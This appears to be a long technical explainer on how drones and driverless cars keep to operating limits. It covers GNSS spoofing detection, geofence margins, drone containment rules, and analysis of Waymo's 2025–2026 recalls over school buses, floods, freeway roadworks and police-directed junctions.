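Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the gap between the measured and predicted positions, written as metres east and metres north. S is the covariance of that gap, a small table of numbers describing how much it normally varies in each direction and whether the two directions vary together. The formula turns the gap into a single score. If the gap varies equally and independently in both directions, with a standard deviation of σ metres, the formula becomes:

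d² = (east² + north²) / σ²

The software rejects a reading that scores above a threshold, *t*. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that a sound reading scores above *t* is e^(−t/2). The 99% threshold, which rejects only 1% of sound readings, is therefore 2 × ln(100), or 9.21.

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 metres in each direction and a reading jumps to 12 metres east of the predicted position. The score is 12² / 3² = 16, so the software rejects the reading. It would accept any reading within 9.1 metres of the prediction.

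S matters because a 12-metre jump isn't always suspicious. If tall buildings make the east–west readings vary by 10 metres instead of 3, the same jump scores only 1.44 and passes. The test becomes less sensitive if an engineer sets S too high, and raises false alarms if S is too low.

Even with the right S, a 99% threshold produces a false alarm every 100 seconds on average if the test runs once a second. One alarm is enough reason to discard a reading, but not to end a flight. Raising the threshold to 27.6 reduces false alarms to one in a million sound readings, but the test then misses the 12-metre jump.

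### Why a slow drift gets through

A slow drift is harder to catch because the filter's estimate follows it. Suppose a fault or a false signal makes the satellite position drift east by half a metre a second, and the filter takes one reading a second with a gain of 0.25. Each second, the drift adds half a metre to the gap between the reading and the estimate, and the filter then closes a quarter of that gap. The gap stops growing at 2 metres, because a quarter of 2 metres is the same half metre that the drift adds.

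At that point, ignoring random noise, the score is 2² / 3², or about 0.44. This is far below the threshold of 9.21, and the score stays there however long the drift continues. After ten minutes, the position estimate is wrong by almost 300 metres. The drone steers by that estimate, so it ends up about 300 metres west of its route. A geofence check could show it 50 metres inside the boundary when it is actually about 250 metres outside.

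Inertial sensors don't necessarily prevent this, even though they don't use satellite signals. The filter regularly uses satellite readings to correct the position it calculates from the inertial sensors, so its prediction drifts along with the error it is supposed to reveal. Many filters also adjust their estimate of speed, which can further shrink the gap between the prediction and the satellite readings.

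One remedy is to average many gaps, which tends to cancel out random errors but not a steady drift. If 25 successive gaps have independent errors of 3 metres, the standard deviation of their average is 3 / √25, or 0.6 metres. A constant 2-metre gap then scores 2² / 0.6² = 11.1, enough to fail the test after 25 seconds.

But a slower drift takes much longer to detect. If the gap is half a metre, the same calculation needs 400 readings. Real errors may also persist from one reading to the next, for example when a signal keeps reflecting off the same building. Averaging then removes less of the error than the calculation assumes, which can cause false alarms.

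In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) looked for gradual changes in a different signal. Their drone's navigation software includes a learned component that continually estimates how well the flight is likely to go. A second program calculates whether the pattern of those estimates has recently changed. Panda and Guo report that this method detected slow drift with fewer false alarms and missed detections than conventional spoofing detectors and the Page–Hinkley test, a standard method that accumulates small deviations over time. The method depends on how the learned component behaves, so the result may not carry over to a drone with different software.

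### What an independent source adds

A second position source can catch a slow drift in the first if the first source has not been used to correct the second. Suppose the drone in the example also has a camera that finds its position from a map, with the same 3-metre standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference between the two positions is 9 + 9 = 18. The difference exceeds the 99% threshold at √(9.21 × 18), or about 13 metres. A drift of half a metre a second reaches that distance after about 26 seconds. The difference keeps growing, unlike the gap in the filter.

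Comparing camera and satellite position estimates to detect an error works only if the software does so before blending them, because blending may hide a disagreement. If there are only two sources and they disagree, the software can't tell from the difference alone which one is wrong. A third source can help, but two of the three may agree because they share the same error.

Backup positioning equipment can fail from the same cause as the equipment it backs up. Two GPS receivers on one drone protect against a broken receiver, but jamming can disable both. Adding Europe's Galileo satellites may not help, since Military Times reports that Russian transmitters block and falsify signals from both GPS and Galileo. At Durham, vibration made both the satellite and height estimates wrong, so comparing them might not have exposed the error, depending on how the vibration affected each.

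Drones flying together can provide another kind of check. A false signal might shift every drone's calculated position by the same amount, so the swarm still appears to be in formation. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) tests a way to detect this from small differences between the drones' readings. Because the drones are at different distances from a nearby transmitter, these differences don't match those produced by distant satellites.

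The results come from a simulator. With a 1-metre error in each distance measurement, three versions of an earlier method, GNSS-WASP, left between 1.36 and 5.47 square kilometres of the test map uncovered, while the new test left only one map cell uncovered. The test's signal was about 123 times stronger for a 300-metre swarm than for a 90-metre one, so a small swarm gains much less from the method. A lone drone can't use it at all.

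Driverless cars can check their satellite position against nearby roads and buildings. This became important in the Gulf in March 2026, when interference during the Iran war made phones in the United Arab Emirates show their owners out at sea, as Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* (2026) describes. Autogo had just begun running robotaxis in Abu Dhabi. A director at its parent company told The National, in *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026), that the cars check GPS against cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and discard false signals. The method is sensible, but this is the company's own claim, and he didn't say how often the check caught or missed a false position. A reporter took a ride in which the safety officer never touched the wheel, but one ride is too few to estimate the failure rate.

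After the Durham incident, the drone show's operator decided to inspect all its drones' motors and replace worn ones. According to the AAIB, it also planned to work with the manufacturers on a way to stop satellite errors from taking a drone outside its geofence. Until both were done, it would keep a larger area clear around its shows, which gives some protection even when the position estimate is wrong.

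## How does a geofence hold an aircraft, and how much margin does it need?

Even with an accurate position estimate, an aircraft needs room to turn or stop, so a geofence has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary. The distance needed depends mostly on speed, reaction time and wind.

### How the software checks a boundary

A geofence is usually a polygon with a lowest and a highest permitted height. The software checks a drone's height by comparing it with those two limits. To check whether the drone is inside the polygon, it counts how many sides a line running due east from the drone would cross. The drone is inside if the number is odd and outside if it is even, including zero. This works for any polygon whose sides don't cross each other, including one with notches.

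Suppose a field has corners at (0, 0), (300, 0), (400, 200) and (0, 200), measured in metres east and north of a gatepost, and a drone is at (200, 150). A line due east from the drone crosses one side of the field, the slanting eastern one, at (375, 150), so the drone is inside. A line due east from (390, 150) crosses no sides, so a drone there would be outside.

The software must also calculate the distance to the boundary. It finds the closest point on each side and keeps the shortest distance. Here the closest point on the eastern side, (340, 80), is 157 metres away, but the northern side is 50 metres away, so the distance to the boundary is 50 metres.

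A simple fence compares this distance with two thresholds, a larger one for a warning and a smaller one for action. It ignores direction, so it would react to the northern side even if the drone were flying parallel to that side. A predictive fence calculates when the drone would cross the boundary on its present course. Flying due east at 25 metres a second, the drone would cross the eastern side after seven seconds. Predicting the crossing avoids many needless interventions, but it depends on accurate speed and heading as well as position.

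### Fences that warn and fences that block

At the action threshold, some fences only alert the pilot, as British geo-awareness does. Others stop the drone in the air, turn it back, hand the steering to a simpler controller or end the flight. Blocking helps a pilot who is distracted or doesn't know about the limit. But it obstructs a pilot who has permission to cross, unless someone can unlock the fence. A fence with an out-of-date map can also block a lawful flight.

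In January 2025, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, updated its software so that its drones would warn pilots who flew where they shouldn't but no longer stop them, according to Jalopnik's *A Different Kind Of 'Drone Strike'*. DJI said this was in line with "regulatory principles of the operator bearing final responsibility".

Jalopnik objects that the block was a valuable protection against careless or ignorant pilots, and that DJI has in effect removed it for most drones in America. It cites a 2025 study by ASSURE, a US Federal Aviation Administration research centre, which found that DJI made 86.3% of the drones detected. The study also found many flights above 500 feet and a substantial number near airports.

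These figures show how many flights the change could affect, but not whether it has caused more violations. Finding that out would require comparing violations in the same places before and after January 2025. DJI's reason for the change concerns who is responsible for a violation, so it doesn't answer critics who worry about how many there will be.

### Room to turn

A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so a fence that blocks it has to start a turn early enough. If the drone is heading straight at the boundary, it needs:

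margin = position error + speed × delay + v² / (g × tan φ)

The last term is the radius of the turn, where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and φ is the bank angle. At 25 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the radius is about 110 metres. If two seconds pass before the turn begins, the drone covers another 50 metres. Allowing 10 metres for position error brings the margin to 170 metres in still air.

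A tailwind of 10 metres a second raises the drone's speed over the ground to 35, so it travels 70 metres during the delay instead of 50. The drone still turns at the same rate, but the wind carries it an extra 69 metres towards the boundary during the 6.9 seconds of a quarter turn. At the end of the quarter turn, the drone points along the boundary and has used about 260 metres of the margin, but it is still drifting outwards. It stops getting closer only after turning through about 114 degrees, when it points far enough into the wind to cancel the drift. The full margin is about 269 metres.

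Margins this large use up a lot of space. In a square field 500 metres across, a 170-metre margin on every side leaves a 160-metre square for normal flying, about a tenth of the area, and a 269-metre margin leaves no room at all. Slowing down helps more than anything else because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. At 15 metres a second, the still-air margin falls to 80 metres. A predictive fence can also save space when the drone approaches at a shallow angle. At 25 metres a second and 30 degrees to the boundary, the fence needs a margin of only about 50 metres in still air.

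A drone with several rotors can tilt backwards and brake in a straight line, which takes half the distance of the turn. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, uses this shorter distance. It also adds separate allowances for satellite error, map error and the drone's inability to hold its position exactly. If an operator applied the braking formula to the fixed-wing drone above, the margin would be 55 metres too short.

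### The police drone over Poole

All these calculations assume that the drone can fly faster than the wind. On 19 November 2020, the wind over Poole, on England's south coast, was faster than a police drone could fly. The drone was a DJI Matrice 210, a four-rotor aircraft weighing up to 6.14 kg, and its control app had a distance limit of 500 metres from the pilot, which is a circular geofence.

The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) traces the accident to one of the drone's two batteries, which lost its connection 24 seconds after take-off. The pilot had probably not pushed it fully into place. The software registered a large drop in total charge and limited the drone's tilt to about 15 degrees instead of the usual 25. Because a quadcopter tilts to move, this reduced its top speed. Neither the manual nor DJI's website mentioned the restriction.

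By a rough calculation, cutting the tilt from 25 to 15 degrees should reduce the drone's top speed to 76% of normal. The sideways pull of the rotors grows with the tangent of the tilt angle, and air resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so the ratio of the top speeds is √(tan 15° / tan 25°). The normal top speed listed in the manual is 35.8 mph (16 metres a second), so the drone could reach only about 27 mph. This is consistent with the flight data. At one point the drone was tilted 13 degrees into a 33 mph wind and drifting backwards at 7 mph, so it was moving through the air at 26 mph.

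The pilot's forecast was for a 24 mph wind at 400 feet, but the actual wind was mostly between 25 and 35 mph and peaked at 39. He flew downwind towards a target 500 metres away, and the drone drifted past its limit. He ordered it to return home, but it came no closer. He then tried sport mode, which normally allows a higher speed, but the tilt restriction still applied, and changing mode cancelled the return. The crew lost contact when the drone was 806 metres away. As its battery ran low, it began to land automatically, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on an empty first-floor balcony.

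A wider margin would only have delayed the violation. Drifting at 7 mph, the drone would have crossed a 170-metre margin in less than a minute. The AAIB concluded that the drone would not have drifted away if it could have reached 38 mph, the top speed listed on DJI's website for a drone carrying two cameras.

The software had enough information to give a better warning. It could calculate the wind from the drone's movement over the ground, its tilt and its motor speeds. It detected that the wind had reached DJI's limit of 27 mph 71 seconds after take-off, more than five minutes before the recorded drift at 552 metres. But the warning message was "fly with caution", the same wording as for a weaker wind. The AAIB recommended that the app tell pilots to land as soon as possible when the wind exceeds the limit, and that safety messages come with a sound.

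A geofence could itself compare the wind speed with the drone's current top speed. If the two are close, the drone should turn back or land long before it reaches the boundary. The geofence would need to use the reduced top speed, because the figure in the manual can be too high. At Poole, it would have been about 9 mph too high.

### A fence outside the autopilot

A fence inside the autopilot needs no extra equipment, but a fault in the autopilot can disable it. On the German research drones that Adolf and colleagues describe, the monitor shares its hardware with the flight controls. A monitor that used too much memory could interfere with the flight controls, so they wrote most of its rules in a form that needs only a fixed amount. At Salisbury Plain, a navigation fault carried the drone through its geofence.

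Safeguard, a device developed by the US space agency NASA, is a separate unit that enforces rules the crew loads before the flight, including areas to stay in, areas to stay out of, and speed and height limits (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, *SAFEGUARD*). It needs no data from the autopilot or the radio link during the flight. When it predicts a violation, it first sends a warning signal to give the autopilot a chance to turn away. A second signal can end the flight.

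In a test that NASA describes, a drone flew a search pattern and then headed straight for its objective, where Safeguard activated its termination function. The drone stopped operating immediately and fell into a safety net, damaged but possibly repairable. The test shows that Safeguard could end a real flight without the autopilot's help. But one planned success is very little evidence of how often Safeguard would fail, or how often it would bring down a drone flying lawfully.

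A geofence unit that is independent of the autopilot is still vulnerable to jamming if both rely on satellite signals, and to a wrongly loaded boundary like the one at Orlando.

### Room to fall

A drone also needs room to fall after its power is cut, and the buffer zone at Goodwood was based on the same calculation. Without air resistance, a fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, or 4.9 seconds from 120 metres. At 25 metres a second, the drone travels about 124 metres forward in that time. With the 10-metre-a-second tailwind, it starts at 35 metres a second and travels about 173 metres. If the fence cuts the power only at the boundary, the drone therefore lands well outside it.

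For a drone flying straight at the boundary, the distances add up as follows:

| Distance needed (metres) | Still air | 10 m/s tailwind |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 10 | 10 |
| Two-second delay | 50 | 70 |
| Turn | 110 | 189 |
| Margin before the boundary | 170 | 269 |
| Fall from 120 metres | 124 | 173 |
| Total | 294 | 442 |

Air resistance normally shortens the distance a drone travels forward as it falls, but a fixed-wing drone may glide. If it loses power at 120 metres, stays level and glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends, it can travel 1,200 metres. A parachute softens the impact but slows the descent, so the wind carries the drone farther. At a descent rate of 5 metres a second, the drone takes 24 seconds to land from the same height and drifts 240 metres in a wind of 10 metres a second. While preparing a competition that used Safeguard, NASA engineers ended two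 multi-rotor flights in mid-air to measure how the drones fell, and used the data to predict where other drones would land.

### What regulators require

Regulators use much the same distances when they approve riskier drone flights. Their common method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The current edition, JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), divides the space around a flight into zones. In normal operation, the drone stays inside the "flight geography". A contingency volume surrounds it, where the crew has to bring the drone back. The outer edge of this volume is the operating limit. Beyond the limit is a ground risk buffer, where a drone that has crossed it is supposed to come down. In the example above, the turn takes place in the contingency volume and the fall in the buffer.

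The CAA's *COR*, the British version of the rules, normally requires the buffer to be at least as wide as the drone's maximum operating height. For the example drone, that minimum is 120 metres, slightly less than the 124 metres it travels while falling in still air and much less than the 173 metres with a tailwind. The CAA acknowledges that this may not be enough for fixed-wing drones or those with parachutes, and can require a calculation based on the glide, the fall or flight tests.

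The method also covers the "adjacent area" that a drone might enter if it flies away. This area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. A drone with a top speed of 25 metres a second would cover 4.5 km, so the 5 km minimum applies. JARUS assumes that the direction of a flyaway is random, so it uses the average population density of the area, together with any large outdoor crowds within 1 km.

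The operator uses these figures, the drone's size and a rating from I to VI of confidence that the flight will stay under control to determine whether containment must be low, medium or high. If the protection people get from being indoors is not counted, a drone up to three metres across with a rating of II needs low containment when the adjacent area averages fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, medium below 5,000 and high below 50,000. The method does not allow the flight above that density.

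Low and medium containment allow a drone to leave its operational volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours, and high containment less than once in 10,000. An operator can instead show that no single failure above a certain likelihood would cause an exit. For low and medium containment, this covers any failure likely to happen at least once in the drone's lifetime.

At every containment level, the operator must end the flight immediately if the drone leaves its operational volume. Low containment allows this to depend on a crew procedure, but at the medium and high levels, no single failure may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. The CAA lets operators meet this requirement with an independent termination system, a second emergency flight controller, a tether, or a health monitor that acts when a critical function such as navigation fails.

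JARUS generally considers low containment sufficient next to any airspace, provided the flight ends immediately after a breach. The Airspeeder at Goodwood did not meet that condition, because its kill switch had no effect.

### How often do drones really escape?

DCRO, a Dutch association of professional drone operators, argues that these requirements are too strict. Its *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) estimates the rate of exits at about one in 100,000 flight hours, a hundredth of the rate it attributes to JARUS. DCRO collected records going back to 2011 from its members and large operators, and asked DJI for a statement about its professional models.

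The lower rate is plausible for well-maintained drones, but the evidence comes from companies that would benefit from lighter rules. Even with no exits, operators would need about 300,000 flight hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 100,000 hours.

DCRO also quotes JARUS's assumption that termination fails one time in ten. With one exit per 1,000 hours, that gives one flyaway per 10,000 hours. DCRO's rate would give one per million hours.

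The association also argues that a termination system can make a drone less safe. Unmanned Airspace quotes the association's reasoning that such a system is far more likely to fail than the drone is to leave its operational volume. But a failure adds danger only if the system activates by mistake and brings down a healthy drone. If the system doesn't work when the crew needs it, the drone is no worse off than without one.

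Suppose a termination system causes a crash inside the flight area once in 10,000 flight hours, while drones without the system fly away once in 100,000. Over a million hours, termination systems would cause 100 crashes and prevent at most ten flyaways. If people were spread evenly over the whole area, the systems would do more harm than good. But if the flight area had 10 people per square kilometre and the surroundings averaged 4,000, a crash outside would be 400 times as likely to hit someone. Ten flyaways would then be expected to hit 40 times as many people as the 100 crashes.

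DCRO calls for every EU country to collect the same statistics, with compulsory reporting of crashes, injuries and their causes as well as flyaways. Settling the argument about termination systems would also require those records to show how often the systems activated by mistake.

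## Why do driverless cars enter roads they should stay out of?

Many of a driverless car's operating limits can't be loaded in advance, as a drone's geofence usually is. Limits such as a row of cones, the stop sign on a school bus or a police officer's raised hand appear without notice and last for hours or only seconds. When a driverless car enters a closed lane, its perception software may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them but the planning software gave something else priority. The two failures look the same to a bystander, but more training images may help only with the first.

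Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In the United States, a manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, what the defect is, how the company found it and what it will do about it. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can carry out a recall by changing the software or restricting where the cars may drive, without sending any to a garage.

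Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over four kinds of failure. The filings are the company's own brief accounts. In the first three, the box for the cause of the defect is empty, so any explanation has to come from the defect description and the chronology.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus, then left

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped, or began to, but then drove on before the signals ended. Waymo reported the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

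The cause was a feature meant to stop Waymo's cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, by moving out of their way. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. Then a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove off to get out of the way.

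The cars had already responded to the bus, so perception was not the main problem. The prediction was wrong, but it would have done no harm if the planner had ranked staying stopped above making way. Waymo's remedy changed that ranking. Testing the two parts separately might not have revealed the fault, because the feature had worked with the old predictions and the new ones may have been better in most other situations.

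Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and all the affected cars had new software by 17 November. The company reported 12 police citations and no collisions to NHTSA. It considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

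The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises Waymo's cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

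The explanation Waymo gave in December doesn't fit this event, because nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was making way for the bus. The software sent a human assistant a query about whether the signals were active, and the assistant answered incorrectly. The NTSB has not explained why. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped whenever it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replies, but that works only if the software can recognise the arm without help.

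In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the December recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported violations happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The remedy therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the remedy was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the inquiry.

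If 40 of every 100 violations happened in those two months and 60 in the roughly nine school months that followed, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to fewer than seven. To measure the effect properly, investigators would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

### Cars that slowed down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, and the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recalled cars may slow but not stop on faster roads when they detect a flooded lane that they may not be able to cross.

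Waymo doesn't explain why the car drove on after detecting the danger. The software may have been unable to judge the depth, because cameras can't show the road under muddy water. The planner may also have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped in a fast lane. Slowing down is a good response to a large puddle, but it isn't a safe compromise when the depth is uncertain, because a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control.

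A flooded road may still be open, and the filing mentions no sign or barrier. The flood may have been outside the car's operational design domain with no operating limit in place to keep the car away. Waymo created one the same day by changing the cars' maps and adding weather-related restrictions to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

A car can check a stored restriction like this much as a drone checks a geofence, without judging how deep the water is. But someone has to predict which roads will flood. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions may not have covered those streets, because they applied only to faster roads. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy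 when it filed the recall.

### Cars that drove into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. In June 2026, it recalled the 3,871 cars that could drive there without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active roadworks.

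The Phoenix cars did not detect the limit, since Waymo states that they did not recognise the signs. But the roadworks were "pre-planned", so Waymo could in principle have added the closures to the cars' maps. An accurate map would have kept the cars out even if their cameras had missed every sign.

Waymo is less clear about the Bay Area events, which it attributes to the cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the roadworks. It doesn't say whether the cars detected the closure, or how many of the seven events involved each problem.

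A passenger's account doesn't settle the question either. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo in May when it sped through roadworks with police chasing it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he describes merging lanes, construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The car may have failed to recognise the roadworks, or it may have sped up to get clear of the merging traffic.

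Engineers with the car's recordings could tell which explanation is right by replaying the drive in a simulator. They would mark the lane as closed in the perception software's description of the surroundings, then rerun the planner. If the simulated car stayed out of the lane, the fault was in perception. If it still drove in, the planner's priorities were wrong.

Some cases could involve both perception and planning. Perception software often attaches a probability to what it detects, and the planner takes that into account. If the software assigns a 95% probability to a lorry swerving towards the car but only 40% to the cones closing a lane, the planner may steer into the closed lane. Either more certain recognition of the closure or a planner that treated possible closures more cautiously would prevent this violation.

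Recognition also has to come sooner on a freeway, because a fast car needs more room to stop:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

With a one-second delay and firm braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 135 metres to stop from 65 mph and 46 metres from 35 mph. If it first recognises a road closure 100 metres away, it can stop in time only from the lower speed.

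This helps explain one part of Waymo's remedy, which makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in roadworks. The new software also recognises roadworks better and gives them a higher priority than other freeway hazards. Waymo changed its operations too, to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one. Together, these changes address both of Waymo's possible explanations. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

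Twelve of the 13 events in April and May happened on two days. Independent mistakes would probably have been more spread out. Waymo's cars run the same kind of software, so if one fails to recognise a closure, the next is likely to fail too. Waymo doesn't state whether the cars on each day entered the same roadworks, but that would be the simplest explanation. If they did, quickly closing that stretch to the whole fleet after each day's first event might have prevented some of the others.

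### Why the freeway fix did not last

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The violations then started again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, the company changed where and when its cars could drive so that they would meet fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove through coned-off roadworks, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). These appear to be the three cars that California's regulators say entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo reported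 no collisions or injuries in the 11 events.

The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo came to a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris from the road. The Waymo passed the stopped traffic, tried to get around the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back.

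A map of planned roadworks would not have helped, because a traffic break can begin at any time and may move along the road with the police. If Rivers has the date right, this event is not among Waymo's 11 closed-lane events, which end on 9 November, so that count leaves out a closely related kind of violation.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering roadworks where people were working. According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the events in May. The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

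Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway service in other states, though it continued to test there with people behind the wheel. On 19 November, it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, including those with a newer generation of the driving system that the June recall had left out. As of 30 November, the company was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

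The published accounts don't explain why the June remedy failed. The software may have handled the kinds of closure that caused trouble in spring but not others. The cars may also have encountered more roadworks in autumn, when the fleet was larger. Or a later release may have introduced a new fault, as happened with the school buses.

A few months without a car entering a closed road are not enough to show that a fix works. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any. The closures should all be different, because 3,000 trips past the same row of cones would mostly test whether the software can recognise that row.

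Officials can make some temporary limits easier to follow by sending them to the cars as data. In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that provide for areas driverless cars must stay out of during an emergency. Any car already inside must leave, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This could keep cars away from a large fire even if they did not recognise the fire engines. It would be less useful for a traffic break that lasts a few minutes, because the police would have to define the area and send it to the cars before the cars got there.

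### A car that lost sight of a police officer

Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at a police officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms that the car followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view.

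The car detected the officer's signal to stop and obeyed it, but then behaved as if the signal had ended when the officer disappeared from view. A signal to stop normally applies until the officer waves the driver on. Software can follow this rule by storing the command and keeping the car stopped until it detects a release, even if it loses sight of the officer.

The officer may leave without waving the car on, and a car that keeps waiting could create another hazard by blocking the junction. The software therefore needs other grounds for moving, for example if the traffic lights are working again and no officer has been visible for some time. The published accounts don't describe which rule Waymo chose. It finished installing the new software on 6 November, so there has been little time to find out whether it works.

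### Most of the cars had detected something

The four failures differ in what the cars had detected before they went wrong:

| Operating limit | What the car detected | What it did | Waymo's explanation | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped for a school bus | The bus | Stopped or slowed, then left too early | New predictions triggered the feature for making way | Staying stopped now has priority | More violations and a new federal inquiry |
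| Stay out of flooded roads | Water that might be impassable | Slowed but drove on | None | Weather and map restrictions, with permanent remedy still to come | Service pauses in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Stay out of closed freeway lanes | Phoenix: not the ramp signs. Bay Area: unclear | Drove into roadworks | Other hazards took priority, the cars did not recognise the roadworks, or both | New software and better information on closures | Eleven more events, a California ban and another recall |
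| Obey an officer directing traffic | The signal, until traffic hid the officer | Stopped, then moved off and collided | The car lost sight of the officer | New software by 6 November | Too early to judge |

Only the Phoenix cars clearly failed to detect the limit. Infobae attributes Waymo's trouble with roadworks to differences between a car's stored map and the changed road, and to the difficulty of recognising moved cones and workers' gestures. This explanation fits the Phoenix cases well and may fit some of the Bay Area events. But better sensors would probably not have kept a car stopped behind a school bus if its planner prioritised making way over waiting.

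The difference also affects which safeguards would work. A runtime monitor enforcing a simple rule, such as never passing a school bus with its stop arm out, could have stopped a car whose perception software had correctly detected the arm. In Phoenix, a monitor that relied on the car's perception software would not have reacted, because that software had not detected the ramp closure. The monitor would have needed a separate source, such as a list of planned closures from the road authority.

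Waymo's recall filings cover only the failures that the company identified and decided to recall its cars for, so they don't show that most robotaxi violations come from bad planning. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, some earlier Waymo recalls concerned low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles. Chains and gates are also used to close roads, and the cars in those collisions may have failed to detect them.

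### What a low crash rate does and doesn't show

Waymo generally responds to safety concerns by saying that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. Rivers cites its claim that they are in 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) independently analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

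If the 95% figure is accurate and the comparison is fair, people are much less likely to be in a serious crash with a Waymo than with a human driver over the same distance. But the figure is little guide to the danger for someone repairing a freeway, because driving near roadworks is a small part of all driving and hardly affects the average.

If a car had a one in 100 chance of killing a worker each time it entered a closed lane, eleven entries every 40 days would lead to about one death a year on average. Waymo's cars make more than half a million trips a week, so their overall crash rate could still be far better than that of human drivers. But the danger to road crews would be serious, and keeping the cars out of closed lanes would remove it without losing the safety benefit elsewhere.

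None of the 11 events involved a collision, which is reassuring but weak evidence. If each event had the same independent chance of a collision, that chance could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

It would be more useful to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter a closed lane per thousand closures they pass. People break these rules too. Six vehicles passed the school bus in Austin, and only one was a Waymo. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the company did not include those rates in its filing.

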